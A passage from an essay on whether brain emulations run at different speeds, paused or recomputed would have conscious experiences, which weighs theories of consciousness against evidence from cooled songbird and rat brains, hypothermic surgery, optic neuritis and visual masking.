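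Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru's biological computationalism is a more specific account of what digital machines lack. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) describes its two main requirements. One is hybrid computation, in which continuous changes and discrete events affect each other, as when a shifting electric field alters when a neuron fires. The other is that processes at different scales, from molecules to whole networks, depend on one another and on the supply of energy too closely to form separate layers. *From cacophony to hierarchy* describes a digital computer, by contrast, as discrete and clocked, with each level hiding the details of the one beneath.

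An article about the proposal in Research in Estonia (2026) calls for machines grounded in "the constraints of real-time physics and energy". Neither requirement includes a rate, though the phrase might suggest that a conscious machine has to keep pace with a brain. In Neuroscience News' *Consciousness May Require a New Kind of Computation*, Milinkovic and Aru deny that their argument is "biology or nothing" and say that a new material could work if it supported the right kind of computation. Such a machine might be very fast. BrainScaleS already combines continuous voltages with discrete pulses at k = 10,000, though its parts don't depend on one another across scales as a living cell's do.

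Speed might matter because of how a brain uses energy. Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru’s Biological Computationalism* describes the energetic properties of biological material as constitutive of the computations that support consciousness. If those properties include the rate at which a system uses energy, speed matters, because a brain running at k = 1000 with the same energy per spike would need a thousand times the power. Milinkovic and Aru would have to explain why the rate itself matters, beyond the way energy use constrains the computation.

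*Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* identifies a more general weakness in their whole account, which is that they have not fully established why these features should be part of consciousness itself and not just of the way biology happens to produce it. Kleiner's *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth, makes the related point that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Continuous change in physical time is not unique to them, since the voltages inside a digital chip also change continuously, although engineers design the chip so that the values between 0 and 1 make no difference to the program.

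### When the hardware decides

Defenders of integrated information theory would examine those chips and ignore the program. They measure consciousness by a quantity, Φ, that depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another. Campero and colleagues reproduce an example with three small devices, each built from three on-off units. All three devices count input signals, produce an output after the eighth, and pass through the same cycle of eight overall states, but their units are wired differently. One device forms a single whole with a rich causal structure and a high Φ. Another forms a single whole with a simpler structure and a lower Φ. The third splits into two smaller systems with hardly any structure.

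For these theorists, a loop between two simulated neurons therefore does not by itself create a loop in the machine. When a program like NEST runs, the physical causes are the computer's circuits, which fetch numbers from memory, change them and put them back. Kanai and Ma describe an argument by Findlay and colleagues (2024) that an ordinary computer can simulate another system perfectly and still, by the theory's measure, not share its experience.

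Chalmers has asked why a computer doesn't inherit a high Φ from the system it simulates. Defenders of integrated information theory are supposed to consider every level of description and keep the one with the highest Φ, and the simulated system is one such level. Campero and colleagues answer that Φ stays low at every level, because all the simulated causes act through components such as the processor.

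Changing k doesn't affect this. The same processor, at the same clock speed, could run a small model at k = 1 and a large one at k = 0.001, and its circuits would affect one another in the same way in both cases. Analogue hardware might do better, because its circuits physically feed back on one another. But the example of the three devices doesn't specify how long a step lasts, so it gives no reason to prefer one speed for an analogue machine.

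Kanai and Ma reply that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious should say which causal structure it lacks. Defenders of integrated information theory can answer that it lacks direct effects between units, which their theory requires. The two sides disagree about whether one neuron's effect on another is still the same causal relation when it passes through a processor and a memory.

Electromagnetic field theories also focus on the hardware. Johnjoe McFadden holds that experience depends on the field that the brain's electrical activity creates. A field can combine information from many neurons in a single physical thing, which might explain how an object's colour, shape and place come together in one experience. Campero and colleagues mention an experiment in which neurons in an animal's visual cortex fired in synchrony when the animal attended to a stimulus and out of synchrony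 when it didn't. This gives only limited support to a field theory, because synchronised firing could have its effect through the neurons alone. The experiment also concerns attention, which Lamme would distinguish from experience.

McFadden predicts that conventional computers will never be conscious. In an emulation, the brain's electromagnetic field would be a set of stored numbers, and the computer's own field would depend on its wiring and clock. Slowing the simulation would not make that field resemble a brain's.

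A machine that physically reproduced the brain's field could run at many speeds. A brain rhythm of 40 cycles a second corresponds to a wavelength of 7,500 km in empty space, so the field's delay across the brain is negligible. At k = 1000 the wavelength would be 7.5 km, still far longer than the brain. It would shrink to 15 cm only at about k = 50 million, where different parts of a brain-sized machine would fall badly out of step. Engineers can't scale the speed of light along with everything else, so the theory does imply an absolute speed limit, but it is about fifty times Hanson's million.

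### What a recurrent processing theorist could accept

Deadlines are the easiest to accept, because Lamme's account of learning already implies that feedback must arrive while the neurons it reaches are still active. But this deadline scales with k, so it gives no reason to doubt that a slow emulation in a slow world has experiences.

Recurrent processing theory is also compatible with a fixed window of physical time. Lamme leaves open how long conscious processing must last, so a theorist could specify a duration in physical milliseconds. But that would be an addition to the theory, and nothing in Lamme's evidence favours it.

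A recurrent processing theorist who adopted biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, would have to abandon the functionalism that Mudrik and colleagues attribute to the theory, but could keep the rest. Seth claims that life is necessary for consciousness, not that it is enough, so recurrence could still distinguish conscious from unconscious vision in living brains. Lamme's evidence from people and animals would fit this version equally well. Under this version, no digital emulation would be conscious, even at k = 1.

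Integrated information theory would require a deeper change. Its defenders agree with Lamme that a purely feedforward system is unconscious, since its Φ is zero. But they count inactive elements as part of a system's causal structure, whereas Lamme requires neurons to exchange signals. A field theorist could keep recurrence as the process that synchronises neurons, but experience would then depend on the resulting field, and anything else that produced the same field would also produce the experience.

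Someone who accepts recurrent processing theory and believes that slowness alone could remove experience has to defend a fixed window of physical time for recurrent processing. They would need to justify the window's length by something that does not scale with the speed of the emulation.

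## Pauses, gaps and computation out of order

An operator can pause an emulation for any length of physical time, during which the emulation's own clock stops. At k = 0.001, the durations of a headache on the two clocks differ by a factor of a thousand, but a pause can make the gap between the clocks arbitrarily large. Pauses are therefore the sharpest test of which clock experience follows.

The philosopher Derek Shiller has asked what happens if someone stops a computation partway through an experience and restarts it a thousand years later. Either the experience lasts through the whole pause, or the subject feels nothing until the restart. He also asks whether the experiences of a machine whose clock ticks once in a millennium would come and go with the ticks. Campero and colleagues quote Shiller and credit these questions to his 2025 paper *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming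 multiprocessors*, which is mainly about hardware that works on many computations in turn.

### What each answer costs

Perhaps the emulation feels nothing during the pause and notices no gap afterwards, because nothing in its state records one. This answer fits recurrent processing theory best, since the emulated neurons exchange no signals while the machine is stopped. But it implies that a single experience can have parts a thousand years apart. If the pause comes halfway through the exchange of signals that produces the experience of seeing a lamp, half the physical basis of that experience occurs before the pause and half after it.

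Alternatively, the experience lasts as long as the pause. A state would then have to feel like something while nothing happens in it, and a copy of the same numbers on a disk in a drawer might feel like something too. Salom considers a similar case, in which he alters his sand computer so that it never erases anything. The beach then holds a complete log of an hour in the simulated man's life, including the moment he smashes his finger. Salom dismisses the idea that every row sustains a man frozen in that instant as "somewhat ridiculous". Someone who thinks a pause prolongs a headache has to explain why the paused state hurts and the old rows don't. They could say that the machine will continue from the paused state, but then whether it hurts now depends on whether anyone restarts the machine in a thousand years.

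Integrated information theory doesn't support the view that a paused emulation is conscious. Its defenders count inactive elements as part of a conscious system, but a silent neuron contributes by being ready to respond, and no element of a stopped machine is ready. If an engineer changed one stored voltage during the pause, no other voltage would change until the restart. A pause blocks every mechanism that would otherwise have become active. Campero and colleagues mention a suggestion by the philosopher Colin Klein that anaesthetics work by blocking such mechanisms.

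A third possibility is that the interrupted experience never forms. This requires the fixed window of physical time discussed above. It implies that the emulation will later remember and describe something it never felt, and that whether it is seeing the lamp now could depend on whether the operator is about to stop the machine.

Solé (2007), in *Consciousness, brains and the replica problem*, draws a more drastic conclusion. He uses a thought experiment about a replica to argue that any temporary shutdown of brain activity irreversibly ends the conscious experience, although he accepts that people have recovered from severe hypothermia after having no detectable brain activity. If he is right, the person who has the second half of the headache is not the person who had the first half. This concerns who feels the pain and leaves open how long the pain seems to last. If the argument also applied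 to digital machines, it would imply that any conscious experience they had ended after each update, because they stand still between updates even when nobody has paused them.

### A slow run as a series of pauses

At k = 0.001, a simulator that updates each neuron every 0.1 ms of simulated time does so once every 100 ms of physical time, on average. Between updates, the neuron's stored voltage does not change. A headache lasting ten minutes of simulated time takes six million updates per neuron, so the slow run already includes six million short pauses for each neuron.

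The machine as a whole is never idle, because it is always busy with some other neuron, and one might object on that ground. A faster computer would avoid the objection by finishing each step in 0.1 ms and then doing nothing for 99.9 ms. The speed factor would still be 0.001, but everything would stop between steps. The computer could then run two steps at a time and idle for 199.8 ms, then four steps, and so on, doubling both figures each time. After 22 doublings, it would run the first seven minutes of the headache without a break, stand idle for nearly five days and then run the last three minutes.

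Anyone who says that the original slow run feels like a week but that the five-day pause adds nothing must say at which doubling the idle time stops counting. Anyone who says that slowness is harmless but that a long pause destroys the experience it interrupts has the same problem. The argument makes it hard to apply one clock to slow runs and the other to pauses, but it doesn't favour either clock.

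A defender of a fixed window can answer the challenge. Suppose an exchange that takes 100 ms at full speed must finish within 500 ms of physical time. It can then include up to 400 ms of idle time, in one pause or many. In the original slow run, every exchange takes 100 seconds, so the emulation feels nothing. After ten doublings, the computer runs for 102 ms between stops, and an exchange that starts at the right moment can finish in time. After 22 doublings, almost every exchange finishes in time, and the emulation has a nearly normal headache with one experience missing in the middle. This answer is precise and consistent, but the defender still needs an independent reason for choosing 500 ms.

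The argument also depends on digital hardware. In an analogue machine like BrainScaleS, the voltages change continuously while it runs. A slower run on such a machine would not be a series of pauses, so someone could treat slowing it and stopping it as different in kind.

### Stopping at 60 ms and at 150 ms

Suppose an emulation at k = 1 is in a dark simulated room when a lamp flashes. The operator stops the machine for an hour, either 60 ms or 150 ms after the flash by the model's clock. If recurrent processing begins about 100 ms after the flash, as Lamme's figure suggests, a pause at 60 ms falls during the feedforward sweep, while a pause at 150 ms comes after about 50 ms of recurrent processing of the flash.

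| View of the pause | Stopped at 60 ms | Stopped at 150 ms |
|---|---|---|
| The emulation feels nothing | It sees darkness, then the flash | It starts to see the flash, then carries on seeing it |
| The experience lasts | It sees darkness for an extra hour | It sees the flash for an extra hour |
| The interrupted experience never forms | It sees the flash as usual | It never properly sees the flash |

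At 60 ms the emulation is still experiencing the dark room, so if pauses prolong experience, this one prolongs the experience of darkness. The bottom row depends on when the permitted window opens. If it opens at the start of recurrent exchange, the emulation loses only a moment of darkness to the early pause, but if it opens at the flash, the emulation loses the flash as well.

Afterwards, the emulation gives the same report in all six cases. Spikes that were on their way when the machine stopped arrive on schedule, by the model's clock, after the restart. (A living brain doesn't stop so neatly, since its chemistry continues when its blood supply fails.)

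### Integration windows

The right-hand column of the table assumes that the experience of the flash is under way by 150 ms. Herzog, Drissi-Daoudi and Doerig (2020) give some reason to doubt this. As Mogensen describes their study, people watched a stream of vertical lines in which two lines had small offsets in opposite directions. When the offsets came within 290 to 450 ms of each other, they cancelled out and had no effect on what people saw. With three offsets, at 0, 330 and 490 ms, only the first two cancelled, although the second and third were closer together. A continuously sliding average would not produce this result, which suggests that the brain collects visual features in separate windows of about 450 ms and updates experience once per window.

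If so, a pause at 60 ms and a pause at 150 ms both interrupt the unconscious gathering of material for a later percept. If the operator stops an emulation for an hour at 200 ms while it is watching the three offsets, the second offset still arrives at 330 ms on the model's clock and still cancels the first.

Suppose the operator deletes the second offset from the simulated stream during the hour-long pause. After the restart, nothing cancels the first offset, because the third falls outside the window, and the emulation sees it. So during the pause, the machine's state does not yet settle whether the emulation will report the first offset. Lamme thinks consciousness begins as soon as recurrent processing does, so he would probably say the emulation was already seeing the offset at 200 ms. He would then have to say that in the unaltered run, the emulation saw the offset and later lost all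 trace of it. He has said similar things about people who don't report what their visual cortex has processed, but here the supposed experience leaves even less behind.

Herzog and his co-authors write of gaps between conscious percepts, which suggests that the emulation experiences nothing while the window is filling. If a percept lasted 50 ms in every 450, eight out of nine randomly timed pauses would fall in a gap and only lengthen a period in which the emulation already felt nothing. Mogensen thinks their evidence supports sudden changes in the content of experience rather than gaps. The mind could hold each content until the next one replaces it, as a liquid crystal display holds a picture.

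Under recurrent processing theory, a brain would need some continuing exchange of signals to hold an experience, and a pause stops every exchange. A paused brain would therefore not hold its last experience the way a display holds its last picture for the hour, because the display keeps shining throughout. The existence of the windows is also disputed. Mogensen cites a review by White (2018), who found the evidence for discrete frames of experience unpersuasive.

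### Order on the machine and order in the model

Even without pauses, a simulator can compute events out of order. These events are never more than one communication interval apart, which is far too short for anyone to perceive which came first. No existing simulator would therefore make an emulation hear a telephone before seeing a flash that preceded it.

A simulator with more freedom could come closer. Suppose an emulation's visual and auditory areas had no effect on each other for 300 ms. The program could compute the whole response to a ringing telephone before the response to a flash that came 100 ms earlier in simulated time. A judgement about which came first needs signals from both, so the program must compute it afterwards, from simulated arrival times that put the flash first. In general, the program can ignore the simulated order only where that order makes no difference to anything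 inside the emulation. If experience depends on how states affect one another, it follows the simulated order. Someone who ties experience to physical time could hold that the emulation heard the telephone before it saw the flash, but would have to accept that it sincerely remembers the flash coming first.

*The Physics of 'Now'* illustrates the same idea with a robot that keeps its most recent data in a register of conscious focus and its older data in registers that serve as memories. In this picture, the flow of time is the movement of information into and out of the register of focus. In an emulated robot, information would pass through that register in the simulated order, whatever the machine's schedule. During a pause, the last data would stay in the register, but nothing would flow. The paper puts "experience" in quotation marks and treats the word "conscious" as replaceable by the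 mechanical description, so it explains the robot's sense of time without showing that the robot feels anything.

A machine can also run one emulation during another's pauses, for example by alternating between two people's emulations every millisecond. Campero and colleagues repeat Shiller's questions about such cases, including whether the experiences would merge or take turns within a single subject. Shiller describes two coherent positions, that many minds can share a cluster of processors and that the cluster can have at most one mind, and he sees no clear way to decide between them. Recurrent processing theory gives some support to the view that many minds can share the processors, because neither emulation's neurons ever send signals to the other's.

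That support is weaker if the physical parts matter. In *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, Shiller (2026) calls a system "enbrained" to the degree that the same components carry out the same parts of its algorithm over time and serve no other system. Brains meet this standard fairly well, but ordinary computers meet it poorly because they reuse general-purpose hardware for whatever comes next. If enbrainment helps to determine which mental states belong together, the length of a pause matters less than whether the same parts resume the same roles afterwards. A machine with a dedicated circuit for each neuron could stop for a thousand years and restart with every part in its old role, whereas an ordinary computer may reassign its parts within a millisecond.

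### Computing the same moment twice

In the earlier example of two cells linked by a gap junction, the program made four passes through one simulated millisecond and kept only the result of the last. It would be odd if a headache hurt four times as much, or happened four times, because of how the program solved an equation.

There is good reason to think it wouldn't. The first pass through each new millisecond starts from the previous millisecond's final result, so the discarded passes never join up into a history longer than a millisecond. None of them contains a complete round trip between two visual areas, let alone 100 ms of recurrent processing. They also fail Kanai and Ma's test, which requires a disturbance to have the same consequences in the machine as in the brain. If an engineer raised one cell's voltage by 1 mV at the end of the second pass, the error would shrink to 0.1 mV in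 the third and 0.01 mV in the fourth.

The same reasoning gives a different result for longer repeats. Suppose an operator runs the whole ten-minute headache, deletes the result, restores a backup from before it began and runs it again. The deleted run contained thousands of complete exchanges and, very likely, some complaints. If experience follows simulated time, the emulation had a headache in that run too, and deleting the record doesn't undo it. Runs could even overlap in Salom's log of rows in the sand. He points out that a second writing head, placed at any earlier row, must produce the same effect as the first. The simulated man could then be smashing his finger at one end of the beach while recovering from it at the other, and there would be no single answer to what he feels now.

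Doubling the hardware raises the same issue. Campero and colleagues describe Nick Bostrom's example of a computer that is gradually split, for instance by inserting an insulator along its wires, until two computers are running the same program. On a functionalist view, this should produce two identical experiences. Anyone who accepts that result would find it hard to deny that running the program twice in a row also produces two.

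### Mirroring and atomism

None of this shows that a slow headache would feel like a week. That would follow only if experiences felt as long as the processes behind them last, which one theory of how experience is structured could imply. Mogensen describes the theory as a mirroring principle and attributes it to Ian Phillips. It holds that an experience that represents some temporal property must have that property, so a person can experience a change only if their experience itself changes.

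Suppose a ball crosses a simulated room in half a second. At k = 0.001, the emulation's experience of the ball changes over 500 seconds of physical time. If the experience lasts that long, then by the mirroring principle the crossing seems to take more than eight minutes. At k = 1000, by the same reasoning, it seems to take half a millisecond, which is too quick to see as movement. At either speed, the emulation would say it took about half a second. Suppose the operator then stops the machine for an hour with the ball in mid-air. If the experience continues through the pause, the ball seems to hang there for an hour. If the experience stops, the principle doesn't determine whether the parts before and after the pause form one continuous experience.

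A defender of mirroring can avoid these results by measuring the experience in simulated time. The experience and the crossing then both last half a second at every speed, and a pause adds nothing to either. But the principle concerns the real duration of an experience, and it gives no reason to measure that duration by the model's clock. Mogensen calls mirroring controversial, and Dennett and Kinsbourne's example of dated letters illustrates the alternative view that a brain can represent a duration without taking that long to do so.

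Geoffrey Lee's atomism is one form of that alternative. In his view, experience consists of brief states, or atoms, each representing a stretch of time longer than itself. A single atom could represent the ball's path over the last half second. Slowing the emulation, or pausing it between two atoms, moves the atoms further apart in physical time but doesn't change what any of them represents, so the emulation would still see the ball cross at the usual speed.

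Atomism helps less when the pause falls inside an atom. If each conscious state takes 100 ms of recurrent exchange to produce, stopping the machine halfway through leaves half an atom on either side of the pause. An atomist then faces Shiller's question again on a smaller scale, and has to say whether an atom must be brief in physical time or only in simulated time.

Lee also concludes that only the atoms have a felt duration of their own, so there would be no answer to whether the whole headache felt like ten minutes or a week. Mogensen disagrees because he thinks we can add up the atoms' felt durations. If a slow emulation goes through the same atoms as the original brain, and each feels as long as it did in that brain, the total is the same at k = 0.001 as at k = 1.

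## Evidence from slowed brains and mistimed input

Nobody can yet run an emulated person at two speeds and compare the results, but experimenters can slow part of a living brain by cooling it, which slows the chemistry behind nerve signals. Disease can delay the signals a brain receives, and surgeons sometimes stop a brain's activity almost completely and restart it.

### Cooling a songbird

A zebra finch repeats a song motif that lasts 0.5 to 1 second and is made of syllables of about 100 ms. The timing varies by only about 1 per cent between renditions, so small changes of speed are easy to detect. Long and Fee (2008), in *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*, placed a small electric cooler over HVC, a forebrain region that helps produce song. Cooling lengthened the motif in all ten birds, by 16.9 to 44.9 per cent, so the slowest song ran at about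 0.69 of its normal speed.

All parts of the song slowed by nearly the same proportion. For each degree of cooling, the fine structure within syllables stretched by an average of 2.88 per cent, the intervals between syllable onsets by 3.05 per cent and the intervals between motifs by 3.19 per cent. The sounds changed little. Long and Fee suggest that neurons in HVC activate one another in a chain, each firing one brief burst per motif. Cooling would make every step take longer, and the delays would add up. A slow emulation also goes through the same steps in the same order, with each taking longer.

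The match with uniform scaling isn't exact, because silent gaps stretched somewhat more than syllables. Cooling a second region, RA, which HVC drives, had no detectable effect on the song's timing, although 10 °C of cooling cut the steady firing of RA neurons in anaesthetised birds to two-fifths of its normal rate. Cooling can therefore change a brain region a great deal without changing the speed of the behaviour it supports. In canaries, *Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway* reports that syllables stretched until HVC was about 5 °C colder, after which many complex syllables broke into shorter pieces. Only HVC was cold, so its slowed activity may have fallen out of step with circuits still running at normal speed, a problem that uniform scaling would avoid by slowing everything together.

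These experiments also cover a very small range of speeds. Long and Fee found that each degree of cooling stretched the song's motif by 2.83 per cent on average. If that rate compounded, a thousandfold slowing would take about 250 °C of cooling. Every speed these birds reached was between k = 0.2 and k = 2, a range that even the fixed window of 50 to 500 ms imagined earlier would allow.

### Temperature and judgements of time

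Birdsong is behaviour, and it is weak evidence of how long anything seems to a bird. Monteiro, Rodrigues and colleagues (2023), in *Using temperature to analyze the neural basis of a time-based decision*, came closer to measuring experienced duration by training rats to judge time. The rats heard two tones and chose one port if the interval between them was shorter than 1.5 seconds, or another if it was longer. The experimenters then changed the temperature of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions, by −5.1, −2.7 or +1.5 °C. Cooling made the rats choose "short" more often, and warming made them choose "long" more often.

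Suppose cooling slows the rat's timing process to 0.9 of its normal speed. After 1.6 seconds, the process has reached the state it normally reaches after 1.44 seconds, so the rat chooses "short". An emulation at k = 0.1 that listened to our world through a microphone would make the same mistake on a larger scale, judging ten seconds to be one second.

Monteiro and colleagues confirmed that cooling stretched the pattern of striatal activity and warming compressed it, but they measured this in anaesthetised rats, not in rats doing the task. Other measures didn't scale with temperature. The neurons' baseline firing rate fell with both warming and cooling, and the rats' movements towards the ports slowed slightly in both cases.

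People's judgements of time shift with body temperature too. Wearden and Penton-Voak's *Feeling the heat* (1995) reviewed experiments from 1927 to 1993, most of which warmed their subjects. Subjective time almost always ran faster when people were warmed, and it ran slower in the few studies that cooled them. Hines, Poulter and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency matters*, explain the idea with a simple clock. If a person has learned that ten cycles of some brain rhythm make one second, and warming speeds up the rhythm, the ten cycles might finish in 0.9 seconds. The person would then stop too early when asked to mark out a second.

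Heat probably does not simply speed up a chemical clock. Hancock (1993), in *Body Temperature Influences on Time Perception*, points out that a strict version of that hypothesis requires the same relationship between temperature and timing in everyone. Wearden and Penton-Voak thought arousal was a more promising explanation, and that people in most of the studies had probably been counting.

van Maanen, van der Mijn and colleagues (2019), in *Core body temperature speeds up temporal processing and choice behavior under deadlines*, sat people in water at 38 °C and asked them to reproduce an interval they had learned. As their bodies warmed, they produced shorter intervals, but their hearts also beat faster, so arousal could again be responsible. In another task, they had to decide before a deadline which of two shapes was flickering faster. They answered sooner in the warm water, and the best-fitting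 model implied that they settled for less evidence, not that they gathered it faster. Warming people is evidently not the same as running their whole minds at a higher k.

Even uniform warming would not show whether felt duration follows the brain's own time or physical time. If warming ran someone's brain at 1.05 times its normal speed, the brain would do 63 seconds' worth of processing in one minute of clock time, and the person might judge that 63 seconds had passed. If felt duration follows the brain's own time, the minute felt slightly longer. If it follows physical time, the minute felt like a minute and the person misjudged it. The experiments record only the person's judgment, which would be the same on both views.

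### Late signals from one eye

Optic neuritis, an inflammation of the optic nerve, damages the insulation around nerve fibres and delays signals to the brain. According to *Simulating the Effects of Partial Neural Conduction Delays*, the visual cortex's main response to a changing checkerboard normally peaks at about 100 ms. *Dichoptic Metacontrast Masking Functions to Infer Transmission Delay in Optic Neuritis* (Bruchmann, Korsukewitz and colleagues, 2016) cites an early study in which the response came 35 ms later on average when the stimulus was shown to the affected eye. The delay sometimes disappears within two or three years, but *Vision and Vision-Related Measures in Progressive Multiple Sclerosis* found that it could persist for years after the inflammation.

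These patients can still see with the affected eye, so conscious vision apparently doesn't require recurrent processing to begin within some exact time after a stimulus. The damaged nerve adds a roughly fixed delay before the signals reach the cortex, but neurons there can then exchange them at the normal speed. In a slow emulation, the exchange itself takes longer, and optic neuritis doesn't test the effect of that.

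Differences in delay can affect perception. In another study that Bruchmann and colleagues describe, patients judged whether flashes to their two eyes were simultaneous, and their judgements implied that the affected eye lagged by 44 ms on average. A dark filter over one eye creates a similar mismatch in healthy people by delaying that eye's signals. A pendulum swinging from side to side then seems to move nearer and farther away in an ellipse. This is the Pulfrich effect, which *Interocular Differences in Spatial Frequency Influence the Pulfrich Effect* attributes to the delay of one eye relative to the other. Uniform scaling would preserve the illusion at every speed for an emulation watching a simulated pendulum.

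### Stopping and restarting a living brain

The nearest biological equivalent of a pause is deep hypothermic circulatory arrest. Surgeons cool a patient, stop the circulation while they repair a major blood vessel, then restore blood flow and rewarm the patient. *Quantitative Electroencephalography Monitoring in Type A Aortic Dissection Surgery* describes how electrical activity recorded from the scalp faded and then stopped as the temperature fell, and gradually returned to its continuous baseline during rewarming. *The Role of Deep Hypothermia in Cardiac Surgery* gives 30 to 40 minutes as the longest safe arrest for the nervous system.

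Deep cooling may also fail to silence the brain completely. *A Systematic Review of How Cardiopulmonary Bypass Parameters Influence Electroencephalogram Signals* reports that electrical silence began at temperatures from 7.2 to 23.1 °C in different patients, with a mean of 13.6 °C. Most patients have not reached electrical silence at 20 °C, which is still within the usual range for deep hypothermia, according to *Hypothermia during Surgical Treatment of Type A Aortic Dissection*. A feasibility study, *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, obtained usable recordings from nine of its 36 patients, and three of those nine showed slow delta waves while their circulation was stopped. Even a flat recording doesn't guarantee that every neuron is silent, since scalp electrodes pick up only the combined activity of many neurons.

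Patients can nonetheless wake from the operation with their memories and personality intact. This is good evidence that a brain's structure can preserve what a mind needs to resume, even when electrical activity stops. It doesn't refute Solé's view that a shutdown ends the original conscious experience, because a new subject with the old memories would give the same account of waking up.

These patients also do not tell us what it is like to be stopped halfway through an experience, because they are already under a general anaesthetic and their brains wind down gradually. The feasibility study looked for signs of awareness by playing patients the names of three fruits and showing them pictures during surgery, then testing their memory afterwards. Remembering a fruit would suggest some processing during the operation, but if nobody remembered one, the patients might have experienced nothing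 or might have forgotten it.

### A live camera at the wrong speed

In all these cases except the last, part of the nervous system falls out of step with its surroundings or with the rest of the brain. An emulation connected to a live camera would have a far worse version of the same problem. One second of our world would last 1 ms by the emulation's clock at k = 0.001 and nearly 17 minutes at k = 1000.

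Suppose someone takes five seconds to walk past the camera. She is in view for 83 minutes of the fast emulation's time, but only 5 ms of the slow emulation's, so she is gone before its feedforward sweep gets far. If the camera takes 60 pictures a second, the fast emulation gets a new one about every 17 seconds of its own time, so it sees a series of stills. The slow emulation gets 60,000 pictures per simulated second. Its simulated eyes, like ours, would blend pictures that arrived so close together, and the walker would leave at most a faint smear, as in a long-exposure photograph.

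Neither result would show that the emulation was unconscious. The slow one could see a parked car, because the car stays in view long enough for recurrent processing. It fails to see the walker for much the same reason we fail to see a bullet in flight.

An engineer could help the slow emulation by recording the scene with a high-speed camera and replaying it at a thousandth of normal speed. The emulation would see the walker normally but fall further behind events. After an hour, it would have watched only 3.6 seconds of the recording. This method wouldn't help the fast emulation watch a live scene, because the next part of the scene hasn't happened yet.

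### When one image hides another

Mistimed input can also determine whether an emulation sees something at all. In backward masking, one image hides an earlier one. In a common version, a disk flashes briefly, then a ring appears closely around the place where it was. At the right interval, the viewer sees the ring but not the disk. Bruchmann and colleagues put the interval of strongest masking at about 30 to 80 ms, measured from onset to onset, when both images go to the same eye. *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing* gives about 100 ms for daylight viewing, and notes that this kind of masking disappears when the disk and ring appear at the same time.

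Recurrent processing theory has a natural explanation for visual masking. *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking* reviews recordings from the primary visual cortex in which the mask left the early response to a target intact but suppressed the activity after 100 ms that accompanies seeing it. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* describes an experiment in which signs of feedback appeared in this area about 27 ms after its first response.

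If the ring follows the disk by 40 ms, by a rough calculation the exchange about the disk has run for only 13 ms when the ring's signals arrive and disrupt it. With a gap of 400 ms, the exchange runs for 373 ms before the ring's signals arrive, and the viewer sees the disk and then the ring. With a gap of 4 ms, the ring's signals arrive before feedback about the disk has begun. The visual system can then process the two images as one, and the viewer sees a disk inside a ring.

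Suppose an emulation sees these images on a real screen through a live camera. The table gives each gap in simulated time and the likely result if masking is strongest at about 40 ms.

| Gap on the screen | k = 0.1 | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 0.4 ms: seen together | 4 ms: seen together | 40 ms: disk hidden |
| 40 ms | 4 ms: seen together | 40 ms: disk hidden | 400 ms: seen in turn |
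| 400 ms | 40 ms: disk hidden | 400 ms: seen in turn | 4 s: seen in turn |

At a gap of 40 ms, a person misses the disk, but both emulations see it, because the gap is effectively too short to hide the disk from the slow emulation and too long to hide it from the fast one. The flashes also change length. A 25 ms flash lasts 2.5 ms for the emulation at k = 0.1, and would look fainter unless the experimenter made it brighter or longer.

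Bruchmann and colleagues provide some human evidence that masking depends on when signals meet in the brain, not on when the images appear. They showed the disk to one eye and the ring to the other, because a delay shared by both images would not change the gap at which masking is strongest. That gap averaged 31 ms in eight healthy people. In six patients with optic neuritis, it was 28 ms longer when the disk's signals went through the affected eye, as if the disk had to appear earlier to make up for a delay. The sample was very small. The difference between eyes was significantly larger in patients than in healthy people, but the direct comparison of the patients' two eyes narrowly missed significance (p = 0.061).

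Running the virtual world at the same k as the emulation removes the problem. If the ring appears 40 ms after the disk in simulated time, then at k = 0.1 it appears 400 ms after the disk in real time. The input and the cortex change speed by the same factor, which satisfies the scaling equation.

### A test across speeds

This suggests an experiment. An operator restores the same emulation from a backup and runs it at several speeds in a virtual laboratory. In each run, it sees disks and rings at many different gaps and rates how visible each disk is. Some trials show only a disk or only a ring. Following Bruchmann and colleagues, the operator can then put the ratings on a common scale:

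V = (R − R_ring) / (R_disk − R_ring)

Here R is the average rating at one gap, R_disk is the rating for a disk alone and R_ring is the rating for a ring alone. A value of 1 means the ring had no effect, and 0 means it hid the disk completely. If the averages are 4.5 for a disk alone, 1.5 for a ring alone and 2.1 for both at a gap of 40 ms, then V is 0.2.

Let V_k(g) be visibility at speed k and a physical gap g. The prediction is

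V_k(g) = V_1(kg)

The curves should be stretched or squeezed copies of one another when plotted against physical time, with the strongest masking at 400 ms for k = 0.1, 40 ms for k = 1 and 4 ms for k = 10. They should coincide when plotted against simulated time. If masking instead depended on physical time, it would be strongest at 40 ms of physical time for every k, and the curves plotted against simulated time would not coincide.

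The experiment would be hard to do with people. If a human visual cortex changed speed with temperature as HVC does, warming it by 1.5 °C would move the strongest masking from 40 ms to about 38.4 ms. That shift is smaller than the average difference of 5.3 ms between the two eyes of healthy people in Bruchmann and colleagues' study. An emulation allows much larger changes, but the patients' sessions, which lasted about an hour, would take ten hours at k = 0.1 and about six weeks at k = 0.001.

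If a digital emulation in a virtual world starts each run from the same state and uses the same random numbers, it will almost certainly produce the same ratings every time, apart from rounding errors. Larger differences would point to a fault, such as the machine dropping spikes that arrived late. The test would be more informative for analogue hardware, whose noise might not scale with its speed.

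A pass would show that the relative timing behind masking had survived the change of speed, but not that feedback causes the masking. *Beyond core object recognition* lists two other explanations: the ring's signals may overtake the disk's through a faster feedforward channel, or neurons responding to the ring may inhibit those responding to the disk. *The role of feedback in visual masking and visual processing* argues against feedback because the timing of masking depends on when the target disappears, which should make no difference to feedback. Recurrent processing theory could accommodate inhibition through horizontal connections, since those count as recurrent, but not a purely feedforward explanation. All three mechanisms depend on relative arrival times, so the emulation would pass the test whichever one caused the masking. To choose between them, an engineer could weaken the emulation's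 feedback connections and see whether the masking changed.

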